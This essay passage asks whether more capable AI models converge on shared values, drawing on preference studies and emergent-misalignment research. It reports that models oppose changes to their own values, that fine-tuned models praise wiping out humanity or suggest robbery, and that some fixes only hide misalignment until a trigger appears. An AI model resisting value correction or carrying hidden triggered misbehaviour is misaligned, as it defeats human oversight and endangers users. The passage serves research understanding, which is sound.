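On one account, sympathy began when our ancestors used their own brains to predict what companions with similar brains would do. AI models share a design with each other but not with people. A language model predicts people from patterns in what they write, so it can convincingly continue a grieving person's letter without having anything like a human brain. If that account is right, copies of the same model are more likely to feel sympathy for each other than for us.

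No AI model has oxytocin, so none meets the last condition, inherited bonding chemistry. Before language models became dominant, it seemed that designers might supply a substitute. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) divided human values into three ingredients: values common to mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. They proposed giving an AI system a rough version of the mammalian values and letting it work out the rest by watching people.

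For a rough starting model of human values, Sarma and Hay turned to the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who described seven emotional systems found across mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Care, which relies on oxytocin, leads a mother to tend her young, and grief makes the young suffer when they lose her. A household robot with slightly wrong values might treat the family cat as food because it is nutritious. Sarma and Hay reasoned that a robot that began with a better idea of human attachments could learn from fewer examples and cause fewer accidents while learning.

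The proposal is now mainly of historical interest, because developers did almost the opposite. They began with the written record of human culture and added no mammalian core. The animal record also suggests that such a core would have been a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a capacity for care doesn't determine who receives it. Lions and meerkats are mammals, and so are the chimpanzees that killed their former companions at Ngogo.

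So many of the conditions are missing or altered in AI systems that we can't predict a language model's motives from those of animals. But helping is tied more closely to a species' way of life than to its intelligence, and that finding may still be a reason to ask how developers trained a model before asking how capable it is.

### Testing the frame-problem argument

Heylighen thinks the written record has already given models much of what they need. His argument rests on the frame problem, which he illustrates by counting possibilities. A chess player with about 30 moves available at each of about 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. A 500-word answer from a 10,000-word vocabulary could be any of 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, sequences. No computer could evaluate them all, and Heylighen regards values as the filters that make the search manageable.

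A language model learns its filter from text. At each step it selects among continuations that would be plausible in something a person wrote. Authors usually write what their readers will accept, so the plausible continuations are mostly decent. Heylighen says there is zero chance that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible will suggest human flesh as a raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they acquired their knowledge and their values together.

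But as with the wolf and the octopus, the need for a filter doesn't determine what the filter should favour. Chess programs also have too many possibilities to examine, so they learn which positions are promising. Programmers have made very strong programs for losing chess, in which a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces. These programs need a filter too, but one that favours positions an ordinary chess program would avoid.

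The possibility claim is about minds in general, so it would hold even if every language model turned out to be kind. Heylighen's argument is stronger against the independence claim. The values of a model that learned from human text are far from random, and we can predict a good deal about them. But we can do this because we know what the model learned from, and knowing how intelligent it is adds little.

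Heylighen also describes the training text too generously. He thinks it highly unlikely that the documents include plans for murder or theft, but people have long written crime stories. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models that misbehaved after further training. They identified internal features that caused the misbehaviour, then searched a million web documents for text linked to those features. They repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Readers evidently accept villains in stories, and a model that can continue such stories has learned something about how a villain talks and plans.

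### Whether models' preferences grow more alike

If the shared-values claim were true of language models, more capable models should have more similar preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 models and 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They repeatedly gave each model two descriptions and asked which it preferred, swapping the order to cancel out any tendency to pick the first.

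They then looked for scores that would reproduce each model's choices, assuming that the score of an outcome *x* varies around an average μ(*x*) with standard deviation σ(*x*). The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time.

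No set of scores can fit a model's preferences if the model keeps contradicting itself. The scores fit more capable models better, with capability measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three options formed a cycle in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers also compared the scores of every pair of models and found that more capable models had more similar scores.

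Some of the values they found were far from moral. Judging by its scores, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models placed less value on gaining power by coercion, but they were also more opposed to having their values changed. Preserving one's own values is one of Bostrom's instrumental goals, and no animal is known to pursue it. However, these were answers to hypothetical questions, and a model could have learned to oppose such changes from stories about robots.

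The 2026 experiment in which models had to answer the questions they chose avoids some of this difficulty. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models choose more consistently. The median rank correlation between two models was about 0.79 for types of question, but only 0.5 to 0.6 for paid work in different sectors, such as real estate or manufacturing, where a few pairs hardly agreed at all. Models tended to agree with others of similar capability.

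The models also agreed more in what they wrote than in what they did. When the researchers invited them to write about anything, another AI model classed 336 of the 400 essays as "contemplative". When given free time with web search and a computer terminal, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while OpenAI's GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found the most striking agreement between models. The researchers turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, in which each option expressed a different one of ten standard values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They then counted how often each of five American and five Chinese models chose each value. Every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher, while correlations between pairs of people ranged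 from −0.79 to 0.98.

Part of that contrast comes from the study's design. Each model answered thousands of questions and each person only about 110, so chance made the human profiles much noisier. The average profile of the 47 participants correlated with the models' average at 0.99. The models resembled the average person more closely than many individuals resembled each other, as one would expect of systems that learned from text by many people.

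*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It compares 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey, and places most leading models far from the human average. The two results may be compatible, because how strongly a model favours its preferred values affects its distance from the human average but not the correlation.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the leading models as sharing a highly concentrated core of values, but their figures fit this poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro lies 1.505 units from the human average and the Chinese model Doubao 1.5 lies 0.536 units from it, so the two models must be at least 0.97 units apart. That is over 1.8 times the distance reported for an average pair of people.

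Critics also doubt that forced choices reveal preferences that exist outside the test. *Utility Engineering* made models choose even when they might have been indifferent. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test whose five-point scale had a neutral midpoint, which let a model value lives in different countries equally. When the researchers removed the midpoint, the model ranked the countries.

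Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, embedded similar choices in ordinary tasks, such as writing a news article or a school essay. Across five models, the ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. The figure of ten American lives therefore deserves little weight.

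Measured preferences may not affect behaviour much either. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried to get better work out of models by offering outcomes they preferred, and found no reliable effect. In the Reddit experiment, the values that models stated in a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values behind their choices. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41.

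The similarity in broad rankings has survived these criticisms fairly well. Even if it is real, it may provide no evidence about whether intelligence brings values together.

### Why this agreement looks like shared ancestry

Language models may agree because of shared inheritance, which is also why sharks and dolphins both have backbones. Developers in different countries train models on many of the same web pages and books, use similar network designs, and sometimes train new models on the output of older ones. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pre-training data caused the convergence they found. By the rule used for animals, their 23 models may count as a single case, and testing 106 models doesn't add another.

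Shared training text can explain both why models agree and why they agree more as they become more capable. Suppose each model's scores consist of a pattern that all the models learned from the text plus errors of its own, and that better models make smaller errors. If the pattern has variance *s*² and the errors have variance *e*², the expected correlation between two models is *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²), which rises as the errors shrink.

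When the errors vary as much as the pattern does, the correlation is 0.5. If better training cuts the error variance to a quarter, the correlation rises to 0.8, though the pattern hasn't changed. Two students copying the same essay will likewise agree more as they copy more accurately. Some errors are easy to identify. In the experiment with real tasks, for example, several models often favoured an option because of its position in the question.

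Post-training makes the comparison with shared ancestry less exact. Rival companies separately train their models toward what customers want, which is a form of selection, so some of the agreement between models may be real convergence. If so, it is convergence from a very narrow range of starting points, since the models all start from human text.

AI systems may not tend strongly toward the same values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) found that different post-training methods gave models different values even with the same preference data. Among the 106 models, post-training moved the Qwen family almost directly toward the human average but moved early Llama models in a quite different direction. Any convergence comes from the market for assistants, which is more like an animal's way of life than its intelligence.

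A proper test would need at least two lines of models with separate ancestry. One could learn from human text and the other from experience in a simulated world without human text, making the second the closest AI counterpart to an octopus. Each line would need both weak and strong models, because comparing them matters as much as comparing crows with their less clever relatives. The developers would also have to skip the usual post-training, or at least give each line a different kind.

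Even then, agreement between the lines would rise a little as the errors shrank. The table uses the error variances from the example above and a starting correlation of 0.4 between the two lines' patterns. In the bottom row, capability raises that correlation to 0.8. All the numbers are invented.

| | Weak models | Strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a line | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Agreement between lines if capability has no effect on values | 0.20 | 0.32 |
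| Agreement between lines if capability brings values together | 0.20 | 0.64 |

Agreement between the lines rises whether or not capability brings values together, so a rise alone wouldn't support the shared-values claim. A better test is the ratio of agreement between lines to agreement within them, which stays at 0.4 if capability has no effect and doubles to 0.8 if capability brings values together. This ratio can't be calculated from any of the model studies described here, because all their models belong to roughly the same line.

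The hard part would be keeping the lines separate. Any collection of text large enough to train a capable model is probably full of human values, even if every explicit discussion of right and wrong has been removed. A simulated world avoids the problem of human text, but its designers would still decide what to reward. It may also be hard to find outcomes that systems in both lines understand well enough to compare.

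### Changing a model's values and keeping its abilities

Researchers can change an AI model's values and check what happens to its intelligence, which they can't do with wild animals. Jan Betley and colleagues did something close to this by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

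Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect with bad advice about health, law, money, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model that had learned to give wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Heylighen considers this kind of continuation practically certain not to occur.

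*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that narrow training on medicine, finance or sport led models to give misaligned answers on other subjects 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively. But this spread seems to depend partly on artificial training data. When Wang and colleagues used text people had written naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the retrained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

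Training that makes a model behave worse might also just make it less intelligent. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 narrow datasets and tested them on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. For nearly every dataset, they also trained a control model on the same requests with good answers, and the controls hardly changed.

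In the table, the shift in misbehaviour is the increase divided by the largest possible increase. A behaviour that rises from 20% of answers to 40% has a shift of 0.25. Capability is the average change on tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

| Model | Shift in misbehaviour | Change in capability (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
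| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original capability, and five of those six clearly behaved worse. These models kept much of their intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, despite a substantial change in conduct. The result isn't entirely clear-cut, because most of the models also gave less coherent answers, and the researchers scored misbehaviour only in coherent ones. Still, it is this field's closest parallel to the operation that made brooding octopuses abandon their eggs and start eating again.

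The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, changed least, which might suggest that values are more stable in better models, but two models are weak evidence. Because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, the fine-tuning method left part of most layers untouched. Gemma-4-31B became considerably more deceptive, though it changed little in other ways. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how much it changed.

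These experiments support the possibility claim, at least for models at this level. Values in language models seem to come in bundles that resemble characters. If every value varied separately, training on bad code should have affected only code, but its effects were broader.

Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. A feature they call a "toxic persona" was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Some retrained reasoning models also referred to a "bad boy" persona while working out their answers.

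The bundles probably come from pre-training, as the villain stories suggest. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helps to predict how badly the model will answer it afterwards. So if different models go wrong in similar ways, they may have learned the same villains in pre-training, and their agreement would again count as one case.

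It is also unclear how much a model's final goals change when it becomes misaligned in this way. After the training on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment. This looks more like the model switching between characters it could already play than gaining new values and then losing them.

### How far good training spreads

Evidence is mixed on whether a little good training can improve a model's behaviour as broadly as a little bad training can spoil it. Wang and colleagues report that the harmless examples that restored misaligned models didn't have to concern ethics or safety, though restoring a model's old behaviour may be easier than improving on it. Mazeika and colleagues tried to improve a model's original behaviour by adjusting its preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's political bias fell,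 and the change carried over to new scenarios.

Less encouragingly, Domingues and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that some remedies for emergent misalignment hide it instead of removing it. The treated models pass standard tests but misbehave again when something in the context triggers this behavior.
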